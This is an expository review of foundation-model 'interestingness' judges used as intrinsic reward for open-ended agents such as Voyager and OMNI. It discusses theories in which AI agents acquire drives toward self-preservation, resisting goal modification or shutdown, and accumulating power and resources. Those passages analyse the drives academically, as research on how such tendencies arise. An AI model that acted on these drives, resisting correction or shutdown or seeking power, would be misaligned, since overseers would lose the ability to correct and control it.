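# Foundation-model judgments of interestingness as intrinsic reward for open-ended agents

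## Intrinsic reward, interestingness and instrumental drives

An open-ended agent is a learning system meant to keep acquiring new skills or discoveries without a final goal. It always has more things to try than time to try them, so it needs a way to choose. Since 2023, several research groups have used a foundation model, a large neural network trained on vast amounts of human text and sometimes images, to make that choice. The model rates possible tasks or situations by how interesting they are. The groups use these ratings either to select what the agent practises next or as the reward from which it learns. Below, *judge* means a foundation model used in this way; some papers use the term "model of interestingness".

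A foundation-model judge learns what is interesting from people, who write a great deal about survival, wealth, tools and power. According to a line of argument that goes back to 2008, these things are useful to nearly any capable agent, whatever its goal. An agent rewarded by such a judge might therefore pick up some tendencies to seek them and miss others. The question is which tendencies it would pick up from the judge, and how.

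Most of the agents concerned learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each observation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

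Extrinsic reward is what the environment or its designer gives for success at a task, such as points in a game. It is often rare. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last. With that reward alone the agent never reached the goal in any trial, and so had nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is intrinsic reward, which pays for exploring or learning and not for success at an outside task. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the standard way of combining the two:

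$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\mathrm{i}},$$

with $r_t^{\mathrm{e}}$ the extrinsic part, $r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$ the intrinsic part and $\beta$ the weight on the second.

In the maze, Burda and colleagues used prediction error as the intrinsic part of the reward. A second network predicts what will follow each action, and the worse its prediction, the higher the reward. As its predictions for a room improve, the reward there falls and the agent can get more elsewhere. With this bonus, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. The group also ran agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward, and one version collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. This is less surprising given that, as the group remarks, designers lay out games so that a player who looks for new things makes progress.

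### Why hand-made measures of novelty failed

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching a television that shows random noise, because the next frame never becomes predictable. This is the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

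The problem arises because prediction error does not distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's ignorance and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink. Hou and colleagues still called the problem open in 2025, and recent tests support them, though the severity varies. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a common novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent using a goal-directed method, even after it had found the goal. Its success rate fell by only about 11%, against 8% for the other agent, so the television mostly took up its time and had less effect on whether it completed the task. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports worse results in a world with some unpredictable cells.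 One curiosity formula from 1991 failed completely, and its successor from the same year ended with a mean prediction error of 2.94, higher than the 2.35 reached by random wandering.

An obvious fix is to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Hou and colleagues set the reward to the expected error of the predictor's previous version minus the error of its current version. Both versions predict television noise equally badly, so the reward is close to zero and the agent has no reason to stay. When an agent chooses among tasks instead of places, the corresponding measure is learning progress, the recent change in its success rate on a task. Learning progress is zero for tasks that are impossible or already mastered.

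Rewarding learning progress deals with noise, but not with triviality. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Every arrangement is learnable, so learning progress stays positive and the agent never moves on to anything else. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which an agent works through every possible layout of the furniture in a house. Both are illustrations rather than experiments. In each case the agent really is learning and there is no noise to filter out, so a better estimate of learning cannot fix the problem, which is that nobody would think the lessons worth having.

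Some measurements suggest that rewarding novelty alone helps agents little in a world with many things to do. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, from drinking water to collecting a diamond. On a score that rewards breadth, human experts reached 50.5%, and the best agent trained with the game's own reward reached 10.0%. Two agents trained with only an exploration reward reached 2.1% and 2.0%, barely above the 1.6% of random play. All the artificial agents had only a million steps, so these results cover only early learning.

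These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Prediction error is a fair sign of unexplored territory until an agent starts maximising it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this pattern more exactly. The reward a designer writes down is a proxy for the true objective. Optimising the proxy at first improves performance on the true objective as well, but beyond some point further optimisation makes that performance worse.

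### The proposal of 2023

Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop trying to write a formula for interestingness. People can recognise an interesting task, and they write constantly about what interests and bores them. The group argues that foundation models, having been trained on that writing, already capture a usable sense of human interest, which researchers can draw on just by prompting the model. They deliberately define "interesting" only loosely, as "worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel". Their system uses the model to pick tasks, while in Motif, another 2023 system, a model compares short descriptions of game events and its preferences become the intrinsic reward.

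Earlier the same year, Du and colleagues had made a similar argument based on how people play video games. A person new to a game assumes that keys open doors and that snakes may be enemies, and explores much less well when the pictures no longer have recognizable meanings. Language models have the same background knowledge, so they can suggest goals that are plausibly useful and not just new. The group wanted goals to be varied, feasible in the current situation and in line with common sense. Its example of common sense, that drinking water should rank above walking into lava, already includes a preference for staying alive, treated as part of what humans care about.

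Goodhart's law still applies when a foundation model's ratings serve as the reward. An agent trained on those ratings will find whatever scores well, whether or not it is interesting. The hope is only that trivial variation will earn high scores less easily from a foundation model than from a formula.

### The instrumental drives

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He listed drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His running example is a chess robot that values only winning games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains how this goal gives rise to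 the other drives. The robot would win no games if it were unplugged, so it has reason to prevent that. It would play less chess if someone altered it to value checkers too, so it has reason to resist the change. More computing power and money would help it play better. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that a system that improves itself to learn faster or run better algorithms performs better from then on.

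In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because achieving them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He names five such goals.

- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around can go on working for its goal. The argument needs a goal that reaches some way into the future.
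- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks this more fundamental than survival. It does not cover subgoals, which an agent will revise all the time.
- Cognitive enhancement, which is his counterpart to self-improvement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, and so does information, unless the agent can get by on someone else's expertise.
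- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter, energy and time can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like the ones people feel. He notes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one is useful. This report uses the word because it is short and widely used, without implying anything about feeling.

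Control over the environment is missing from both lists. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power has little explicit role in either author's text, although most of the proposed goals fall under it. An agent must survive to have any power to pursue its aims, and resources, information and better reasoning all increase that power. Control is therefore more a common feature of most of the listed goals than a sixth goal. It still needs to be monitored separately, because an agent can learn to open doors and move objects without living longer or acquiring more resources.

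Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the idea exact. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it at a state $s$ by averaging over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets ½ per step on average, while an agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one and gets ⅔. The group uses such comparisons to prove that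 in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Empowerment, an older measure in the same spirit, measures how many different outcomes an agent can bring about from its current state.

Researchers disagree about how far any of this predicts behaviour. Gallow tested the convergence thesis using decision theory, drawing an agent's desires at random. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but not that power is one of them. Thorstad, another critic whom Tarsney discusses, holds that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not show what they are claimed to show. Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis but thinks its use is limited, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals.

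These arguments also concern agents that reason well about means and ends, which a small network that has learned to chop wood in a game does not do. Such a network could still acquire the same tendencies by inheritance. Bostrom allows that one might predict an artificial mind's motives this way if it derives from a human template. He had brain emulation in mind, and a judge that learned from human writing is a far looser copy, but the idea still applies. Bostrom points out that humans usually value survival for its own sake and accumulate wealth largely for status. An agent may therefore inherit a taste for survival and wealth from people through the judge, whether or not they are of any use to the agent.

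### Four ways a drive can stand to a system

So it matters how a drive got into a system. This reference distinguishes four cases, using its own labels rather than standard terms. Crafter has an example of each. Its player must eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies, and can gather wood, stone, coal and iron to make better tools.

A drive is *written in* when the designers specify it in the prompt or build it into the environment. Hafner designed Crafter to give a reward of +1 the first time a player unlocks each achievement in an episode, −0.1 for every health point lost and +0.1 for every one regained. If an agent guards its health under that reward, the drive is written in, because the designer rewards it directly.

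A prompt or environment can remove an instrumental drive by forbidding it or making it pointless. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival part of Crafter, so the agent didn't need to find food or fight enemies, and kept only the 15 of its 22 tasks that are unrelated to survival. Results from that version therefore can't show whether a foundation model judges survival to be interesting.

A drive is *scored* when the judge favours it without being prompted to. Suppose the judge is prompted only to pick the more interesting of two events, and it regularly picks "the player collects a tenth piece of iron" over "the player reaches an unknown lake". Resource gathering is then scored. The example uses a tenth piece because a first piece might be picked for its novelty alone.

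Finally, a drive is *induced* when the agent acquires it because it helps collect the reward, whether or not the judge's scores favour it. For example, a Crafter agent rewarded only for each new kind of tool would learn to eat, because iron tools take a long time to reach and a starved player can't make them. Burda and colleagues observed an induced drive in Atari games. Their agents avoided dying even though they received no signal that an episode had ended, which made death just another event. Death returned them to the start of the game, which the predictor already predicted well, so they earned almost no reward there. In a game where death led somewhere new, the same reward would have encouraged dying.

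A drive can carry two labels at once, and no single kind of evidence covers all four labels. The text of a prompt or the rules of a modified game show what the designers added or removed, but not what the judge would have favoured unasked. Testing that requires ratings under a neutral prompt, with options that differ in little besides the feature being tested. Only a trained agent's behaviour can reveal an induced drive, and a second run with a different reward is still needed, because an agent that hoards iron may be following the judge's preferences or just taking the shortest way to the next tool. Comparisons of human and model ratings help show whether the borrowed notion of interestingness is a human one. Theories of interest, such as Schmidhuber's idea that it tracks compression progress (how fast an observer finds shorter descriptions of what it has seen), offer predictions rather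 than findings. The drive to keep one's goals is the hardest to study. A Crafter player can move, sleep, build and fight, but no action in the game affects the player's own goals, so an agent has no chance to show this drive there.

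## What theories of interestingness predict about drives

The main theories of interestingness are about learning and were not meant to explain instrumental drives. But each specifies what makes something interesting, so we can work out which drives an agent would have reason to acquire if its reward followed that theory.

### Interest as compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer that stores everything it perceives and does, and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of this history. A description is a program that reproduces the history, and a shorter program means that the observer has found more regularity. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols and saves recording the path of every falling apple in full. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while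 the description is still getting shorter. Interest is therefore the rate at which beauty changes. In its simplest form, the intrinsic reward for learning between steps $t$ and $t+1$ is

$$r^{\mathrm{i}}_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}),$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is the history up to step $t+1$, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the observer's compression programs before and after learning, and $C$ is the number of bits each needs to describe that history. Both programs must describe the same history. Otherwise new observations would lengthen the second description and hide what the observer had learned.

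Suppose an agent watches a lamp switch between on and off at every step for 1,000 steps. Before the agent notices the pattern, it stores one bit per step, or 1,000 bits. Afterwards it can store the rule, the starting state and the number of steps in, say, 50 bits, so it earns a reward of 950 for noticing the pattern. It earns almost nothing from another 1,000 steps of the same lamp, because the rule already covers them. If the lamp flickers at random instead, the 1,000 steps take 1,000 bits to store however long the agent studies them, so it earns nothing. Schmidhuber makes the same point with an agent that sits in the dark and another that faces a screen of white noise. Both have boring data, because neither can compress its history any further.

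This reward directly encourages self-improvement, because the agent receives it for getting better at modelling the world. It also encourages survival, though less directly. Schmidhuber's agent maximises the sum of its rewards over the rest of its life, and he notes that this sum takes into account the possibility of making that life longer. An agent with plenty left to learn therefore has a reason to stay alive, which would make survival an induced drive. That reason would weaken in a world with few patterns left to find. The theory also does not guarantee that a curious agent will be careful, since Schmidhuber assumes that better explanations of the past are always useful and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

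More memory and processing time would help the agent find shorter descriptions, so it would have some reason to acquire these resources too. It would have little reason to pile up goods. Ten identical pieces of iron are easy to describe once the agent knows what one looks like, so the tenth would bring almost no reward. Schmidhuber also separates interest from comfort, treating the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day as an external reward.

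### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness instead of interest. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of a program that plays Go. An observer studies the artifacts produced up to time $t$ and uses them to predict a later one, produced at time $T$. The error of that prediction is $\ell(t,T)$. The system is novel for this observer if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

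$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. The noisy television fails this definition whether its noise stays the same or changes. If it shows one kind of noise forever, the system is learnable but stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to an arbitrary new channel, the observer may keep seeing something new, but the system is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The group also gives a version of the definition that uses code length instead of prediction error, and conjectures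 that the two are equivalent under suitable conditions. This version is close to Schmidhuber's theory, although it describes a whole sequence and his reward applies to a single step of learning.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs new but can't learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may understand them without finding anything new. Google DeepMind's agent AdA trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

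The two conditions do not favour survival, resources or control. Such a preference can enter only through the error measure $\ell$. Hughes and colleagues locate interestingness there, because the observer decides which features of an artifact are useful to learn about. In their example, a research student reading a paper ignores the font and attends to the method. Similarly, an observer who tracks what an agent's tools can do might find a long series of better tools open-ended, while one who tracks only their colour would not. The group suggests that a language model could judge novelty and learnability, and could guide the system from inside as a "proxy observer". The model's judgment of which features matter would then replace $\ell$ and bring in any drives that judgment reflects.

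Such an observer would also limit self-improvement. Hughes and colleagues expect superhuman intelligence to interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it. An agent whose reward came from a human-like observer would gain nothing by improving in ways the observer could no longer follow.

### Forecasting what is left to learn

An agent has to choose what to study next before it knows how much it will learn. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out that compression progress, like most earlier measures, can be calculated only after the learner has done the work. They propose treating interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress. This is closer to everyday use, since people often call a thing interesting because they feel there is more to find out about it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber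 also examine when past progress can support such a forecast.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber combine a new object with everything the learner already knows and ask how short a program could produce both within a given number of computing steps. Allowing more steps shortens the program only when the extra computation reveals a pattern. This never happens with noise, but it does with objects that contain patterns of their own. The most interesting objects reveal patterns in what the learner already knew, or become much easier to describe using that knowledge.

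Suppose the learner has followed this curve to a point $t$, and the last drop came at $m$. The gap $t-m$ is the stagnation length. Under two of the three sets of assumptions that the paper considers, the probability of any further drop is roughly

$$P(\text{further drop}) \approx 2^{-(t-m)},$$

leaving aside a correction that depends on the logarithm of the length of the data. The two points lie on a scale of program complexity, measured in bits, and each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of another discovery. The size and number of earlier drops matter little by comparison. This differs from many working systems, which look mainly at how large the recent progress was.

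How much progress to expect depends on how the data are assumed to have been produced. The length prior treats data as if someone had typed them at random, and favours short strings. The algorithmic prior treats data as the output of a program typed at random, and favours strings with simple explanations. Suppose the best description found so far is 20 bits longer than the complexity level the search has reached. A further drop is then about 19 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the expected saving from it is about 10 bits instead of 2, so expected progress is about 95 times as large. The speed prior, a third assumption, penalises long computations and predicts almost no further progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute part of this prediction to the extreme running times in their theory, which no physical computer could reach.

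To test whether the results hold at realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, running each program for up to 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs in a system that rewrites strings of letters, 34 million in one that updates a row of cells, and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as stagnation grew, much as the theory predicts, although the speed prior gave less pessimistic estimates than in theory. The outputs of tiny programs may be a poor guide to richer data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long history of discoveries to be a better sign of more to come for things like weather or living organisms, which have patterns at many scales.

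Their measure depends only on an object's history of compression, so a pile of iron and a poem with the same history are equally interesting. An agent that used this measure alone would not inherit a taste for wealth or safety. It could acquire such drives only by finding that they helped it keep learning.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also argue against relying on a language model's judgments of what is interesting. They accept that Zhang and colleagues' OMNI system works in practice, but doubt that its method will generalise. The model in effect estimates what a person would want to learn next, but an artificial learner knows different things and learns differently, so it might gain more from something else. Language models also have no special ability to predict what they themselves will soon be able to compress. In areas people have not yet explored, it is unclear how well a model could tell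 promising directions from unpromising ones.

The paper does not test this argument, since its experiments included no language model. The argument also applies less to OMNI than to a system in which the judge's ratings are the whole reward. OMNI measures the agent's own learning progress and uses the judge to filter out boring tasks, so it has some information about what that agent can learn. But the mismatch between people and artificial learners has a consequence for drives that the paper does not discuss, which is that a judge's standard for what is worth learning, if it comes from people, may include things that are useful to them but not to the agent.

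### From "worthwhile" to power

In Zhang and colleagues' loose definition, an interesting task must be not only new but also worthwhile, a condition the compression theories lack. They explain that people often sense what will help them learn new skills or reach goals "much later", as when children pick up skills in play without knowing what they will use them for. The argument that follows is this reference's own inference from that explanation.

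If a task is worthwhile because it may help with later goals, and nobody knows yet what those goals will be, then its worth is its usefulness averaged over the goals that might come up. Let $w_g$ be the weight of goal $g$, with all weights adding up to 1, and let $V_g(m)$ be how well an agent with some means $m$, such as a tool or a skill, can achieve that goal. Then

$$W(m)=\sum_g w_g\,V_g(m).$$

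This is close to the POWER measure of Turner and colleagues, which also averages over many possible goals. Their reward functions correspond to the goals here, and the probabilities of those reward functions correspond to the weights.

So a judge that rates worth in this way should favour general-purpose means such as money, tools and, above all, skills, and an agent that learns from its ratings should come to seek them. Turner and colleagues' main definition of power assumes an agent that always acts in the best possible way. They admit that this can give odd results. For instance, some course of action would win the lottery, but that doesn't give anyone the power to win it. They therefore offer a second version that counts only the best policy the agent has. Suppose an agent can reach five final states, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. If it knows nothing and acts at random,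 it can expect ½. If it learns how to reach three of the states and picks the best, it can expect ¾, and if it learns to reach all five, it can expect ⅚. Its power has grown although it has not moved or acquired any resources. Since a judge of tasks is rating things to learn, the argument predicts a drive towards self-improvement at least as clearly as one towards resources.

The first step, from "worthwhile" to "useful later", is open to doubt. Experiments with Motif suggest that a model's ratings can reward steps towards later discoveries, but people may also single things out for reasons unrelated to use. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) studies such choices in mathematics, testing what predicts which theorems people will select from a large library of formal proofs.

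### An axe and a shell

Whether averaging over goals steers the agent towards general-purpose tools depends on whose goals are averaged and how they are weighted. Suppose an agent can pick up either an axe or a rare shell, and will later have one of four goals. The axe is enough to achieve three of them, and the shell is enough for the fourth. If all four goals are equally likely, the axe is worth 0.75 and the shell 0.25. Now suppose the judge learned from people who care a great deal about shells and give the shell's goal a weight of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The axe falls to 0.3 and the shell rises to 0.7. The order changes once the shell's goal has more than half the total weight.

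The example leaves out much of Turner and colleagues' definition. In the example, each goal either succeeds or fails, whereas their agent collects discounted reward over time. The example also compares two objects instead of two states, ignores how long each object takes to fetch, and doesn't let the agent carry both, which would serve all four goals.

Turner and colleagues recognise that power depends on the weights given to possible goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Their theorems avoid this dependence by taking any set of rewards, reassigning them among the states in every possible way, and counting how often each option comes out ahead. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this count reveals little about how any particular agent will behave, because an agent maximises the values it has,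 not a reshuffled version of them. His objection also has force here, because a judge trained on human writing has not drawn its goals at random and is supposed to supply the uneven weights of human interests.

For some choices the weights make no difference. In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every prospect the other does and at least one more. A living agent can usually bring about whatever would happen if it were dead by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power as death. The same is true of free information, which the agent can always ignore. No set of weights would make death or ignorance the better choice in these cases. The choice between an axe and a shell does depend on the weights, because each makes possible something the other does not, and Tarsney notes that most real choices involve such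 trade-offs. One would therefore expect judges trained on different people's writing to agree about the worth of staying alive and finding things out, and to differ more about particular tools and treasures.

Another way to avoid the weights is to count outcomes, as empowerment does. Researchers have used empowerment to study how people play. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. But trivial differences can inflate a count. Thorstad shows this for Turner and colleagues' theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Like the endless rearranging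 of silverware, Dreamland offers many options but none that anyone would want. A judge with human interests could recognise that the options are all alike, so its weights would correct the measure as well as bias it.

Even with equal weights, the most powerful option isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path has a power of ¾ and another ⅔, yet the first is the best choice for only a third of the possible goals. A judge that rated options by their average value across goals would send the agent down the first path, which would leave it worse off for most goals.

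### Objections to the argument

One objection is that an interesting task must also be new, which works against hoarding. In their Crafter experiments, Zhang and colleagues classed tasks such as "collect N wood", with N from 2 to 10, as boring. Suppose the first log brings a reward of 0.75 and novelty halves the reward for each log after it. An agent could then gather logs forever and never receive more than 1.5 in total, twice the reward for the first. With novelty included, the argument predicts a drive to acquire new kinds of means, but hardly any drive to accumulate more of the same. An agent that needs a lot of wood to make the next new tool could still build up a large stock, but that drive would be induced. The novelty requirement affects survival even more, because staying alive is never new. A judge asked for interesting events might therefore give it little credit, even though it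 helps with almost every goal.

Thorstad objects that something can be useful for many goals without every agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This objection applies less to an agent trained on a judge's ratings, because the agent is rewarded for acquiring tools and doesn't have to work out that they are useful. But the judge learned from people with scruples like Thorstad's, so it might rate a useful object lower if the agent had to steal it. Thorstad also points out that wanting some power is far from wanting as much as possible, and the argument doesn't imply that a judge would reward unlimited accumulation.

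The most serious objection is that the judge learns from text and does not compute an average over goals. The argument holds only if human writing already reflects something like that average, through many remarks about what turned out to be useful. That is plausible for axes and money. But people write more readily about unusual things than about things they rely on every day, so the weights a model learns may reflect how often people write about a goal more than how often they have it. A rare shell could get its weight of 0.7 from a few enthusiasts who write a great deal.

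Researchers could separate the two possibilities by describing to the judge an imaginary world in which axes break at the first blow and shells open most of the doors, then asking for ratings under a neutral prompt. If the judge still rated the axe higher, its ratings would reflect what people usually write about axes. If it rated the shell higher, its ratings would reflect usefulness in the world described, and the comparison with power would be fair even though the judge never calculates power.

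## What the prompts of Voyager and Intelligent Go-Explore ask for

The test with axes and shells needs a neutral prompt, but researchers who build agents mostly want them to perform well, so they tell the model what to look for. Two well-known agents, Voyager and Intelligent Go-Explore, show how much those instructions can determine what the model chooses. Both agents act on the model's choices directly, without first training a reward on them, so the prompts are the best record of which preferences the designers asked for.

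### How Voyager plays Minecraft

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent for Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Players start with wooden tools, then move on to stone, iron and diamond. The agent uses the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for most of its reasoning, in several separate roles, and never updates the model's weights.

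In Voyager, one instance of GPT-4 reads a description of the player's situation and past tasks and proposes a new task, such as mining three logs. A second instance writes a JavaScript program for the task, using ready-made commands for walking, mining, crafting and fighting. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 receives any error messages along with hints such as how many more iron ingots the player needs. A third instance then checks the player's state against the task and, if the task is incomplete, suggests what to change. After four failed attempts the agent moves on, though it can return to the task later.

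When a program works, Voyager adds it to a skill library with a short description. For each new task, it looks up the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can build on them. For instance, a program for smelting iron can call an earlier one for making a furnace.

Voyager found 63 different items on average in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of three other agents built on language models. AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. The other two agents, ReAct and Reflexion, never made even a wooden tool. The table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed to reach each level of tools, and how many of its three runs reached that level.

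| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3) | 94 (3) | 135 (3) | never |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 (3) | 9 (3) | 29 (3) | never |
| Voyager | 6 (3) | 11 (3) | 21 (3) | 102 (1) |

Voyager's library mattered little at first but more later. It also helped another agent, AutoGPT. Wang and colleagues put each agent in a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. AutoGPT completed none of them without the library, but with it completed three at least once in three attempts.

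To test GPT-4's choice of tasks, the group replaced it with random choice from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The agent then discovered 93% fewer items. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the choice of tasks matters, but weak evidence about interestingness. The group attributes the drop to some tasks being too hard when attempted out of order, and a random order may well put a diamond sword before a pickaxe. A sensible order would avoid this problem whether or not the tasks were interesting.

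A fixed list of ten steps leading to a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's choices. But the measure was the number of different items collected, and a list aimed at one diamond gives an agent little reason to collect anything else. Other parts of the system also had large effects. Removing the check on whether a task had succeeded cut discoveries by 73%. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and GPT-4 still chose the tasks, the agent found less than a fifth as many items.

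### Reading the curriculum prompt

The prompt for Voyager's automatic curriculum, the component that proposes tasks, is written in the player's voice. It begins with three aims: to discover as many diverse things as possible, to accomplish as many diverse tasks as possible and to become "the best Minecraft player in the world". The prompt therefore makes improving at the game a goal from the start, alongside variety.

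The prompt then lists the information GPT-4 will receive, along with some instructions. GPT-4 should propose putting on better armour if the player owns it, and opening an unknown chest if there is one. For health and hunger, the list only includes a note that a value above 15 (out of 20) means the player is healthy or not hungry. It includes no instruction to eat or retreat when the values are low.

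The prompt then lists eight numbered criteria. The first requires GPT-4 to act as a mentor and suit the task to the player's progress. The second requires it to be specific about which resources to collect, what to craft and which creatures to kill. The third gives sample task formats, which begin with "Mine", "Craft", "Smelt", "Kill", "Cook" and "Equip". The list ends in "etc.", so other tasks are possible, but most of the samples are about getting or making things, and none is about going somewhere or watching something. These samples come before the word "interesting" first appears. The fourth rules out tasks that are too hard for now.

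Criterion 5 in Voyager's prompt is that the next task should be "novel and interesting". Under this criterion, the player should look for "rare resources", upgrade equipment and tools with better materials, discover new things and not keep doing the same thing. When Voyager goes looking for iron, its search doesn't show whether GPT-4 finds iron interesting, because the prompt already asks for resources and better equipment.

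Criterion 6 lets the player repeat a task to gather more resources for a harder one, but only when necessary. This discourages hoarding and makes materials a means to new achievements. The published results don't show whether Voyager hoarded anyway, because they list the kinds of items it collected but not the amounts.

Criterion 7 forbids building or digging a shelter, even at night, when Minecraft's monsters come out. The stated reason is that the player wants to explore and not stay in one place. This rules out one form of self-protection, but the group still calls for armour.

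Criterion 8 excludes tasks whose success GPT-4 could not confirm from the player's status. The version of GPT-4 used could read only text, so it could not see, for example, whether four torches were in place. The criterion therefore rules out all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, which are the main ways a Minecraft player reshapes the world, grows a steady supply of food and gets goods from others. This practical limit on checking removed much of the drive towards control, along with one route to resources. The ban applies to tasks and not to actions, so Voyager's programs still place a furnace when a task requires one.

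The ban is also broader than its stated reason requires. Voyager's prompt for the instance that checks success includes a worked example of planting a wheat seed, which GPT-4 can confirm because farmland and wheat are listed as nearby. Voyager also built a house when people looked at the screen and gave it feedback.

### Survival in Voyager

Voyager adds information to the prompt gradually so that GPT-4 starts with simple skills. At first the prompt includes the player's equipment, position, nearby blocks and a short list of basic items, such as logs, coal and pickaxes. Nearby creatures are added after five completed tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day only after 15. GPT-4 therefore chooses the first 15 tasks without information about the player's health or hunger, so any meal among them must have some other cause, such as the prompt's sample format for cooking.

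The player also loses little by dying, because the software revives it near the closest ground and lets it keep everything it was carrying. In an ordinary game, a player can lose its tools when it dies, so an agent seeking tools would have a reason to be careful. Voyager mostly removes that reason, which makes it a poor test for an induced survival drive, though a better one than OMNI's version of Crafter, which has no survival component.

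Self-improvement, by contrast, is part of Voyager's design. Voyager instructs GPT-4 to write general programs that later programs can reuse, and stores them in a library. The library improves, while GPT-4 itself stays the same. As in Crafter, the agent cannot show a drive to keep its goals, because every prompt begins with the same aims.

### Why a rule is there

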